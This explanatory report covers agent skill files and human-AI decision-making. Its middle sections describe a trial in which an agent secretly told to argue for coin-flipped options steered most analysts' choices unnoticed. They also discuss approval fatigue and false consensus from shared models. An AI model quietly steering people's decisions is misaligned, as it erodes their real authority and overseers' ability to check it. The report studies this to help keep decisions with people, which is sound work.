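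Both versions also tested skills that the model wrote for itself. In the February version, an agent that wrote down a procedure before starting scored about the same as one that did not (1.3 points lower on average). In the current version, one session writes the skills and a fresh session uses them, and the agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Li and colleagues caution that bad content explains only part of this drop, because some agents had trouble finding the new skills and files left over from the first session could interfere with the second.

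Shorter skills did better than exhaustive ones. In the current version, compact skills added 19.0 points and standard-length ones 21.5, while comprehensive documentation added only 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills also gained less than tasks with one to three. Different tasks came with different skills, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the tasks. The pattern is still plausible, because an agent can work out most of what a long manual contains and only needs to be given the few details it can't work out.

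A skill can also make an agent perform worse. Pass rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, typically because the skill prescribed an elaborate method where the agent's own simpler approach would have worked. Li and colleagues suggest that skill writers state when a method does not apply and give a simpler alternative. The effect also depends on the model. Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, tested 31 public skills for web development and found that whether a skill helped one model was only weakly related to whether it helped another. Among helpful skills, rules about what to avoid worked better than long lists of examples.

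Most skills in circulation are probably less useful than those in the benchmark. Li and colleagues counted about two million skills by the spring of 2026 and gave them an average quality score of 6.2 out of 12, compared with 10.1 for the benchmark skills.

### Skills that no person wrote

An agent can write effective skills if it works from experience instead of from memory, according to *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026). The February version of SkillsBench had concluded that effective skills require human expertise that models cannot reliably produce. In SkillEvolver, four copies of the agent try a practice version of the task, each with a different strategy. The system then writes a skill based on the differences between the attempts that passed and those that failed. A separate agent checks that the skill is not just a memorised solution to the practice task, and the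 whole cycle runs once more. With the resulting skills, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 56.9 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 43.6 per cent with human-written skills. The skills cost about $4 per task to produce. Human-written skills still did better on about a quarter of the tasks, typically ones with specialised conventions.

*SkillAlchemy* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) built skills from public documents, keeping an instruction as a general rule only if the sources supported it beyond a single case. These skills scored 55.8 per cent, effectively tied with human-written ones at 54.4 per cent.

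In October, Tao and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Luna scored 60.7 per cent with automatically optimised skills, compared with 56.4 per cent with human-written skills and 45.5 per cent with none. Their optimising agent starts with an almost empty skill. It runs the skill on practice tasks, reads a record of what went wrong, and drafts one or two revisions, which a separate reviewer can reject. It can try up to four revisions per skill. The agent's own instructions are also a skill, which it had already improved by the same procedure. Without that earlier improvement, the result was 55.9 per cent.

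| Field (number of tasks) | No skill | Human-written skills | Automatic skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (14) | 40.0% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| Cybersecurity (7) | 51.4% | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| Natural science (14) | 50.0% | 67.1% | 57.1% |
| Finance and economics (9) | 28.9% | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| Office work (14) | 68.6% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Media (9) | 55.6% | 68.9% | 84.4% |
| Industrial systems (11) | 23.6% | 41.8% | 47.3% |
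| Mathematics (5) | 36.0% | 40.0% | 92.0% |
| All (83) | 45.5% | 56.4% | 60.7% |

Without five mathematics tasks, the overall lead shrinks from 4.3 points to about 1.3. When Tao and colleagues switched to GPT-5.6 Luna, the automatic skills led by 5.3 points, mostly because of office work. Zhang and colleagues' method had beaten human-written skills by 13 points on Claude Opus 4.6, but it scored about two points below human-written skills on GPT-6 Luna. So automatic skills are now at least competitive overall, but neither kind has a secure lead in any field.

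### The case of finance

Finance is one of the fields where human-written skills kept a lead in October, but the lead is thin. Over five attempts at each of nine tasks, they had 17 passes out of 45, against 12 for automatic skills. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the automatic skills led by 18 passes to 17. With GPT-6 Luna in a different agent program, the human-written skills led again, by 13 to 10. Wang and colleagues' automatic skills had already come out ahead in finance in three of their four set-ups.

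*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) tested finance more thoroughly, with nine models and 12 kinds of investment task. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.366 without skills to 0.528 with human-written ones, excluding one model that scored zero throughout. With skills that the models wrote for themselves, the average was only 0.371.

The gains varied widely between tasks. The average score rose from 0.247 to 0.719 on choosing an unconstrained portfolio, but did not rise on extracting standard figures from company filings. Bek and colleagues trace much of the difference to scripts. A portfolio of 30 shares needs a table of 900 numbers that describe how the shares move together. When a model copies such a table into a tool, it changes some of the last digits, which changes the best portfolio. The human-written skills included scripts that took the numbers straight from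 the source. But agents in the no-skill runs also had no finance tools, so the benchmark measures the combined effect of tools and written expertise.

The benchmark does not contradict the October result either. Its models wrote their skills in one attempt, without checking whether the skills worked, and the models in SkillsBench failed in the same way.

### What people still have to supply

People no longer have to write the procedure if a machine can practise the task and check the result. The automatic methods had a considerable advantage, though. Tao and colleagues' optimiser could read the tests and reference solutions for its practice tasks, while the human writers produced general guidance that was not supposed to draw on the benchmark at all. The comparison would be fairer if the writers could revise their files after seeing the same failures.

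Those tests also contain expertise, because someone who knew the field decided what counts as a correct answer. The automatic methods therefore move some of the practitioner's contribution from the method to the standard, which is already hers to set in a human-directed partnership. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method only suits fields where a program can score results reliably. A script can check a reconciliation in seconds, but the surveyor has to wait six months to find out whether she was right about the flower bed, and she may never find out if the owner doesn't let her return.

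People also still know things that the agent does not learn by practising. On tasks that the agent never passed unaided but passed at least 40 per cent of the time with human-written skills, its pass rate with Tao and colleagues' automatic skills was only 29.2 per cent. The comparison slightly favours the human-written skills, because it selects tasks on which they did well. On the 19 tasks that the agent failed both unaided and with human-written skills, its pass rate with the automatic ones was 30.5 per cent, so the agent also learns things by practising that people miss.

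An AI can also learn from an expert that is itself an AI. *Learning by Doing* (2026) compiled skills from successful runs by Claude Opus 5.5 and gave them to cheaper models. With these skills, Claude Haiku 5.5 at its low effort setting rose from 19.1 to 28.9 per cent on a set of banking tasks, still far below Opus 5.5's 57.2 per cent.

All this weakens the case for human-directed partnerships if that case depends on only people being able to provide the know-how. It does not apply to the parts of a skill file that express a choice. Failed attempts would not lead an optimiser to the Harvard lab's refusal to write a student's essay, since an agent that writes the essay would pass most tests of essay quality.

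### Knowledge that resists writing

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how. He called such knowledge tacit. If he was right, no skill file can hold everything a practitioner knows.

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser, and found that none succeeded using written instructions alone. Scientists who got theirs to work had spent time with people who already had a working one. Collins later argued that knowledge is called "tacit" for several different reasons. Some knowledge, such as the surveyor's plaster test, stays unwritten because nobody realises that the reader lacks it. Some depends on the body, such as the feel of plaster that has come loose from the wall. Some belongs to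 a community, such as knowing how bluntly to tell a seller that his house is damp.

Each of these obstacles affects AI differently. An interviewer can bring out what the surveyor forgot to mention, and so can a failed case, which is how the automatic methods work. Bodily knowledge is harder to write down, but a machine can sometimes record it without words, as one did at General Electric. Social knowledge was long the strongest argument against machines, because Collins thought they could learn it only by taking part in social life. Language models have weakened this argument by learning a good deal of tact and custom from text, though they are less likely to have learned the customs of a particular office.

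Polanyi's argument is about what people can tell, but they can also pass on knowledge in other ways. The surveyor could add twenty corrected reports to her skill file, much as Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment used past choices in place of written instructions. Examples can also leave things out. In SkillAlchemy, automatic skills fell clearly behind human-written ones only in media work, where they captured the general procedure but often lost the exact settings needed at the steps most likely to fail. A practitioner who has got a setting wrong before tends to remember the right one. The surveyor's file will keep improving only as long as somebody keeps doing the work and noticing what the file lacks.

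### Who owns a written-down skill?

Shortly after the death of Zhang Xuefeng, a well-known Chinese adviser on university admissions, someone published "Zhang Xuefeng.skill". Its creator had used Zhang's books and interviews to make an agent answer questions with his reasoning and voice. *When workers become 'skills'* (Qian and Yu, 2026) uses the case to introduce a wider dispute. Chinese firms have reportedly turned former employees' chat histories and documents into agents that continue their work. Meta has recorded employees' clicks and keystrokes to train agents.

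An employer can argue that it paid for the work and so owns the records. This argument is strong for documents, because in many countries the employer owns the copyright in what employees write as part of their job. Qian and Yu reply that wages buy labour but not the judgement a person has developed through practice. They argue that current law does not settle the matter, because data protection law covers personal data, intellectual property law covers authored works, and know-how falls outside both. They want workers to be able to consent to or refuse the reuse of their expertise, and to share in the income when firms reuse it.

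Under the older compromise, an employee who left could take her general skill but not the firm's trade secrets. This worked because the skill was in her head, so the firm lost it when she left. With a skill file, both she and the firm can keep the skill, which gives the firm less reason to pay her. A machinist might have had the same worry once General Electric had recorded his movements on tape.

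Even if the surveyor owned her file, copyright would protect her wording but not her method, so a competitor could rewrite the five steps in different words. Some practitioners deliberately give up control, such as those who contribute to Harvard's hub under an open licence. Others try to keep it, and several of the skills tested in SkillBuffBench still belong to the collaborators who contributed them.

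Owning a skill may be worth less to a practitioner if an agent can build a comparable one from public documents or practice runs, because an employer then has little reason to negotiate with her over hers. Her position is strongest where nobody can test the result quickly and the sources are not public. For example, a surveyor with twenty years of private reports on old houses has more to bargain with than an accountant whose reconciliation rules are in textbooks.

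## Who makes the decisions when an expert works with an AI agent?

Records of real use suggest that people mostly decide what to achieve and let AI agents work out how, as a human-directed partnership requires. But in an experiment with professional analysts, the agent's preferences determined most of the choices the analysts were supposed to make, and few analysts mentioned the agent when explaining those choices.

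### What happens in coding sessions

In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, users made on average about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. The study covers sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, classed each as planning or execution, and credited it to the user or to Claude. In a typical session the user wrote about four prompts, and Claude responded to each with around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command.

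Claude took more actions per prompt when it made more of the decisions. It took about eight in sessions where the user made over 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 in sessions where Claude made over 80 per cent of the planning decisions.

Experts handed over more to Claude than novices did. The model rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and who corrected whom. A novice's prompt set off about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's set off 12 actions and 3,200 words. Some of this gap exists because experts do different work. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step up the scale added 9 per cent to the number of actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds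 to about 41 per cent, compared with 140 per cent before the adjustment.

Experts also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user achieved her goal and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices had a verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher had one in 28 to 33 per cent. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4 per cent for novices and 15 per cent for experts. Coding experience mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success in 34 per cent and everyone else in 29 per cent. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a person probably needs competence in her field rather than mastery to direct an agent well.

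All these figures depend on a model's reading of the transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that these readings are hard to validate because many sessions are too long and complex for people to label reliably. It also could not see whether anyone later used the code, and it left out sessions that ran without a user present. The model rated expertise and success from the same transcript, so a user whose session goes smoothly may look more expert than she is.

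The biggest weakness on the question of who decides is how the model credits decisions. If Claude recommends a database and the user replies "yes, use that one", the transcript shows that she chose it, but not whether she would have chosen it without the recommendation.

### Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators

Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, looked separately at who selects what needs doing and who works out how to do it. They gave 244 consultants GPT-4 and a business problem, with no instructions on how to work with the AI. The task ended with a memo recommending a brand to a chief executive. They identified three styles of working from nearly 5,000 exchanges.

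| Style | Share | Who chose what to do | Who chose how | Effect on skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborg | 60% | Consultant | Largely the AI | Learned to work with AI and kept their existing expertise |
| Centaur | 14% | Consultant | Consultant | Deepened their business expertise but learned little about using AI |
| Self-automator | 27% | AI | AI | Gained neither |

Cyborgs argued with the AI throughout, broke the problem into parts and pointed out contradictions. Centaurs used it for help with things like learning about an unfamiliar industry. Self-automators gave it the data and instructions, then accepted its output with few or no edits. No one let the AI choose the tasks while deciding for themselves how to do them.

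A practitioner in a human-directed partnership belongs in the cyborgs' row, but she hands over larger blocks of work and argues with the AI less along the way. This makes it easier for her to become a self-automator. More than a quarter of these consultants were self-automators, even though they were highly trained and knew that someone was assessing their work.

The consultants chose their own styles, so the differences in skill may partly reflect differences between the consultants themselves. Someone keen to understand an industry is more likely to work as a centaur, and would probably learn more than a colleague anyway. Centaurs also gave the most accurate recommendations, but the consultants used GPT-4, which made many mistakes that a current model would not.

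An employer can't easily tell these styles apart. A self-automator who accepts a draft at once and a cyborg who accepts it after an hour of revisions may look identical in the company's data.

### A trial with hidden coin flips

Finding out who determines a decision requires changing what the agent recommends and seeing whether the person's choice changes with it. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial that did this. The 50 participants practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish whether one thing causes another. Each spent about an hour working with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8.

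Participants in the trial played the lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative called Greenfields, which subsidised an advisory service that farms could choose to join. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the board required the service to raise productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent. They estimated the service's effect from the cooperative's records, then recommended either extending it to every farm or ending it.

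The work involved five decisions, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

| Decision | Options | What the choice affects |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost, or yield per hectare | Whether extra spending counts against the service |
| Method of comparison | Levels adjustment, or difference-in-differences | Whether to compare farms as they are now, allowing for known differences, or to compare how much each group has changed |
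| Farms covered | All members, or only enrolled farms | Whether the estimate is about everyone or about those who chose to join |
| Weighting | By production, or equally per farm | Whether large farms count for more |
| Recommendation | End the service, or extend it | The final advice to the board |

The first decision is which measure to use, as it was for the farmer with his fertiliser, and it can determine the result of the analysis. If farms that take the advice grow 5 per cent more per hectare but also spend 3 per cent more, their yield per pound spent rises by only about 2 per cent (1.05 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 1.02). The service then passes the board's test on yield per hectare but fails it on yield per pound spent, even though both calculations are correct.

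For each participant and each decision, the agent had a hidden instruction to argue for one option, chosen by coin flip. It had to stay honest, leave the data unaltered, and stop arguing for the option if the data clearly went against it. Participants did not know about any of this.

On the four analytical decisions, participants sided with the agent 86 per cent of the time. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, so the figure would have been about 50 per cent if the agent had made no difference. An option was 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured its rival. Participants who had already taken a side switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

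The agent's influence on the final recommendation was weaker. The coin flip for that decision moved the choice by 17 points, which may be due to chance (p = 0.069, where researchers usually require less than 0.05). However, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82 per cent of the recommendations from the four earlier coin flips alone, compared with 61 per cent by always guessing the more common answer. They had not planned this analysis, and with 50 participants the improvement amounts to about ten people. The result is still plausible, because an analyst who already has an estimate of 2 per cent and a board that wants 3 has little left to decide.

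When participants justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. They remembered most of their decisions correctly, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026), a detailed German account of the trial, adds that nobody guessed that the agent's position had been set in advance. Participants who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

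People were influenced by information without acknowledging it long before there were AI agents. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents and undergraduates valued houses after seeing altered listing prices. The prices influenced the estate agents as strongly as the undergraduates. The students admitted this, while the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

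KIberblick also explains the trial's result as anchoring, in which the first proposal shapes the discussion that follows. On 77 per cent of the decisions, the agent stated its position before the participant had taken one. On 39 per cent, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Herdağdelen and colleagues attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option", since it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. Many participants may therefore have been persuaded by a good argument, which is how advice normally works, but there were good arguments for both options, and the one each participant heard was chosen at random.

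Some features of the trial probably raised the figure. The agent was instructed to take sides, there was only one task, and the data were synthetic. Participants knew the statistical methods but not the field, and nearly a third had at most two years of analysis experience. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which hardly matters for an effect as large as 72 points but is another reason not to rely on the borderline results.

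An ordinary agent also has preferences, even though they aren't set by a coin toss. When the researchers ran the task with an agent that wasn't told to take sides, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described a similar situation in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager may have the right to choose a project, but if only her subordinate has studied the options, she will usually approve what he proposes, because choosing without information could lead to a much worse project.

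In their model, the manager finds out which project suits her best with probability E, and the subordinate finds out which suits him best with probability e. If she finds out, she picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If only he finds out, she approves his favourite, which is worth αB to her. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests match. If neither finds out, nothing happens. Before she counts the cost of studying the options, she can expect to gain:

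EB + (1 − E)eαB

She has formal authority throughout, but her subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − E)e.

The model also quantifies her incentive to study the options. Increasing E from 0 to 1 raises her expected gain by (1 − eα)B. With a mediocre assistant who is informed half the time and whose favourite project is worth half as much to her as her own (e = 0.5, α = 0.5), that is 0.75B. With an excellent AI agent (e = 0.95, α = 0.9), it is about 0.15B. Her incentive falls by four-fifths, so she studies fewer options, and real authority passes to the agent. This can happen without anyone being lazy or careless, which fits Jadad's observation that a Centaur can turn into a Minotaur without anyone deciding to change it.

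Aghion and Tirole also argue that a manager may benefit from giving up formal authority, because a subordinate works harder on proposals when the manager is less likely to overrule him. That argument is weak for an AI agent, which does the work whether or not anyone overrules it.

The distinction helps reconcile the two Anthropic studies. The 70 per cent in the coding study mostly measures formal authority, because it counts who made a decision according to the transcript. The trial measured real authority. Someone who told the agent to go ahead with difference-in-differences had formally made that choice, but she would probably have made the opposite choice if the coin had landed the other way. The self-automators among the consultants likewise had formal authority over their memos but little real authority.

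The trial does not show that the 70 per cent is an illusion. A physiotherapist who asks Claude Code for a booking system has decided for herself that she wants one. The trial deliberately used evenly balanced choices one level below the aim, such as how to measure productivity, whereas Anthropic's 70 per cent counts both the aim and the choice of approach as planning. Nobody has measured how many of the decisions in that 70 per cent would have been the same if the agent had favoured a different option.

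### When is it reasonable to defer?

Deference means adopting the AI's preferred option on a matter the person was supposed to decide. It is often sensible. An expert who investigates every choice as if she had no agent gets little benefit from having one, and agents are good at much of the work. According to 凤凰网, 55 per cent of analyses of the Greenfields data done without AI had a serious flaw in the method or code, against 6 per cent of those done with it. The median analysis took 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The study assigned the agent's preferences by coin flip, but not who had an agent, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result. The gap is still wide enough that an analyst would be unwise to reject the agent's help with her code.

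The participants also had reason to trust the agent's preferences. An honest recommendation from a capable adviser is normally some evidence that the option is better, and the participants could not have known that this recommendation came from a coin flip.

But an agent's success with code is weak evidence that it has chosen the right aims. The agent can check whether a script runs correctly, but whether Greenfields should care about yield per hectare or yield per pound spent depends on what the cooperative wants. Yield per hectare may be better if land is scarce, and yield per pound if members are short of cash. Neither the agent nor the analyst can tell from the data which one the cooperative wants, so the analyst should ask the board or at least tell it which assumption she made. In the model's terms, e may be close to 1 while α remains unknown, and she can only learn α by looking into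 some of the choices herself.

The participants were new to farming and had no stake in the result, so a practitioner with deep knowledge of her field might defer less than they did. The trial did not test anyone like the accountant who closes her own company's books. It found that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference, so methodological skill alone seems to offer little protection against deferring to the AI.

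Experts sometimes defer too little to an AI. *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (DIW Berlin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 372 Danish general practitioners estimated a patient's risk of a urinary tract infection. An AI diagnosis changed their estimates less than an equally informative rapid test did. These doctors were judging a familiar condition, and they received a single diagnosis instead of an hour of help. How much an expert defers may therefore depend heavily on whether she already has a view of her own.

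Extreme cases appear to be rare, at least in ordinary chat. In 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, Anthropic found the potential for severely compromised judgement in roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Judgement is severely compromised when an AI has shaped a person's beliefs, values or actions so extensively that they can no longer judge for themselves. An analyst who accepts the agent's choice of weighting is far from that state.

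Even so, small acts of deference can do harm when many people defer to the same model. Suppose a hundred cooperatives each hire an analyst, and the analysts all use the same agent and accept its choices. About 91 of them would make the same five choices. Their agreement would look like strong evidence, although it came from one model's tendencies. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn about this kind of false consensus, including in research meant to check whether AI is safe. Each analyst's deference could be reasonable, but their clients would still lose the disagreement that normally shows outsiders how uncertain a result is.

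### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they act, but they ask too often for this to give users back real authority. If every action in a typical Claude Code session needed approval, the user would face about 40 requests, on top of about 9,600 words of session output that take about 40 minutes to read. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts.

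In a 2026 post about a feature that screens Claude Code's actions automatically, Anthropic reported that users approved 93 per cent of permission requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent among users with around 750 sessions of experience.

Neither figure proves that people have stopped paying attention. If 93 per cent of requests are harmless, an attentive user will approve about 93 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may have decided to watch the work and step in when necessary, which could be a better use of their time than approving each request. To measure fatigue, a company would have to plant some bad requests and count how many got through. Airports test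 baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags.

The pressure to approve quickly will probably grow. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, discusses a paper on Anthropic's own staff, whose agents spend more time waiting for human attention than working. He points out that the paper doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. Managers who assume it does may blame careful reviewers for the delays.

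One response is for agents to ask for approval less often. According to Anthropic estimates relayed by Cosmic, a software company, a human appears to be in the loop for 73 per cent of agents' tool uses, and only 0.8 per cent seem irreversible. An agent that asked only about irreversible actions would make about eight requests per thousand tool uses, few enough for someone to read properly.

Scrutinising permission requests would help prevent accidents such as deleted files, but it would not have helped the analysts. The requests concern actions, and no system flags the choice of yield per hectare over yield per pound. An analyst could have checked every request in the session and still let the agent make all four decisions.

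Claude Code's Plan Mode comes closer to addressing the problem, because the user approves a whole plan instead of single actions. Anthropic finds that people most want to use their judgement at this level. However, the agent still proposes the plan before the user responds.

### Ways to keep the decision with the person

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask for the person's view before giving its own. In their trial, participants who had already taken a side held to it 40 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed, while participants overall went against the agent on only 14 per cent of decisions. Having an earlier view seems to help people keep to their own judgement, though most still gave it up. The comparison is rough, indirect evidence for asking first, because people who volunteer a view probably hold it more firmly than people who give one on request.

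*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, tested more directly what happens when experts make a judgment before seeing the AI's. Some of the radiologists recorded a provisional reading of an X-ray first, which took no extra time. They then agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less willing to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Asking experts first therefore makes them more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. It is best suited to choices with no single right answer, where an expert mainly contributes independent judgment.

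The practitioner can also state her view in her specification or skill file. If she specifies yield per pound as the measure because the members are short of cash, the agent has no reason to suggest another until it finds a problem. She has to name the measure, because describing her general outlook isn't enough. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gave two coding agents a question about immigration that many human research teams had already analysed. The human researchers who opposed immigration had tended to reach estimates in line with their views. When the agents' instructions included an anti-immigration view, their average estimate barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. It is reassuring that the agents did not bend the result to please the user, but this also means that telling an agent what you believe is an unreliable way to control which methods it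 chooses.

Another remedy is for the agent to present the best case for each option. Research on anchoring gives some support for this. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked car experts to value a used car after hearing a suggested price, and the price influenced them less if they first listed reasons why it might be wrong. Those experts came up with their own reasons, though, which takes more effort than reading an agent's list. Turner thinks a carefully written instruction file can make an agent state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. The idea is very easy to try, but an agent with a preference may still write one case better than the other.

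An agent can also run the analysis with each decision made both ways. The trial's four analytical decisions give 16 combinations, and an agent could work through them all in minutes. If 15 of the 16 favour extending the service, the board can largely ignore the choices. If only eight do, the board needs to know which choice matters, and somebody has to ask the board what it wants. This method relies less on persuasion than a pair of arguments does. However, it only covers choices that someone has noticed, and nobody had thought of the date column in the accountant's script as a choice.

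She caught the resulting mistake because she knew her suppliers independently of the agent. Anyone who approves an agent's work needs information that didn't come from the agent, such as a sample of the original records, last year's result, or the opinion of a colleague who hasn't read the agent's summary. If she sees only that summary, she is judging the agent's case on evidence the agent supplied. A second copy of the same AI model is much less useful, since it would probably share the first one's preferences. In Aghion and Tirole's model, independent information raises E, and only E gives her real authority. Mitchell and colleagues complain that companies tell users to "audit" and "double-check" what agents produce but give them almost no means of doing so.

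All these remedies take time, so it matters where people apply them. MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, cites work by John Horton and Peyman Shahidi, who found it most efficient to group an agent's tasks together and involve a person at the start and the end. It also cites research by Renee Gosline in which well-placed friction improved outcomes with little loss of efficiency. In the trial, however, earlier choices had largely settled the recommendation by the end, which suggests that involving a person only at that point is not enough. Herdağdelen and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance which decisions need a person's own judgement, and to set aside time for them. At Greenfields, how to measure productivity would have been a good first decision to reserve for the board, which could have settled it in a short conversation before anyone opened the data.

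## When does a person with AI do better than AI alone?

Keeping decisions with a person takes time and can make the result less accurate. Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Most of the evidence on it comes from experiments in which an AI answers a question and a person accepts or changes the answer. For that arrangement, simple algebra shows when the person helps.

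### The reviewer's break-even point

Let a be the AI's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. A person reviews every answer. If the AI is wrong, she replaces its answer with the right one with probability c. If the AI is right, she spoils the answer with probability h. The pair's accuracy is then:

a − ah + (1 − a)c

This is higher than a only if the mistakes she fixes, (1 − a)c, outnumber the right answers she spoils, ah. In other words:

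c/h > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the AI's odds of being right. If the AI is right nine times for every time it is wrong, a reviewer improves its results only if they are more than nine times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

Take a reviewer with c = 0.4 and h = 0.1, so that her ratio is 4.

| AI's accuracy | Ratio needed | Fixed per 100 answers | Spoiled per 100 answers | Pair's accuracy |
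|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.3 | 12 | 7 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 2 | 9.5 | 0.875 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.4 | 9.9 | 0.895 |

She adds five points to the accuracy of an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time and takes 7.5 points off one that is right 95 per cent. Her skill is the same in every row, but a better AI makes fewer mistakes for her to fix and gives more right answers for her to spoil. The pair's accuracy still rises by half a point for each point the AI gains, so an employer who tracks only the pair would see steady progress and could easily miss that the AI alone has been more accurate than the pair since it passed 80 per cent.

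In practice c and h change too. The mistakes that a better AI still makes are probably harder to spot, which lowers c. The reviewer may also come to trust the AI more, which lowers h. If she accepts everything, both are zero and the pair scores exactly what the AI scores. She then can't make the result worse, but there is no reason to have her review it.

### Reviewing only some answers

The condition applies to the answers she reviews, so she should review only batches in which the AI's accuracy is below her break-even point of 0.80. Suppose an AI with an accuracy of 0.95 gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and marks 100 as doubtful, including 30 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy in that batch is 0.70. If she reviews only those 100, she corrects 12 wrong answers and spoils seven right ones, so the total rises from 950 right answers to 955. If she reviewed all 1,000, it would fall to 875.

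The gain is small, and 20 mistakes go out unseen. The gain also depends on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. A random batch of 100 would contain about five mistakes, and reviewing it would do more harm than good.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, has proposed a division like this for radiology. The *Third annual transplant AI symposium* report summarises his keynote, which described a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78 per cent of them on one standard measure, yet showing them its output did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight. The output helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and it made radiologists worse when the AI was uncertain. He suggests that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's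 opinion only if they are unsure.

In Sweden's MASAI breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, image-reading software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms and two read the riskiest, whereas in the comparison group two radiologists read every one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women while the reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the choice of which mammograms to read twice. The trial had no group in which the software worked alone.

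### What experiments show on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations, which let them combine tests scored in different ways. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

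The average combines very different results for different kinds of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the person and AI together did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the pair did 0.19 better. Only 34 results concerned creation, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't.

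Which partner was stronger alone mattered even more. If the person was stronger, the pair did 0.46 better than the person alone. If the AI was stronger, the pair did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. One set of experiments shows this pattern in two tasks that used the same interface and an AI with the same 73 per cent accuracy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone, barely above chance, and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. In identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

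Since a is 0.73 in both tasks, the whole difference comes from c and h. On birds, the pair was wrong 10 per cent of the time and the AI alone 27 per cent, so people must have fixed at least 17 of every 27 AI mistakes, or 63 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but discouraging for a practitioner whose AI has become better at the task than she is.

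In over 95 per cent of the systems in this meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. The negative average therefore applies much more to people reviewing an AI's input than to the division of labour in a human-directed partnership.

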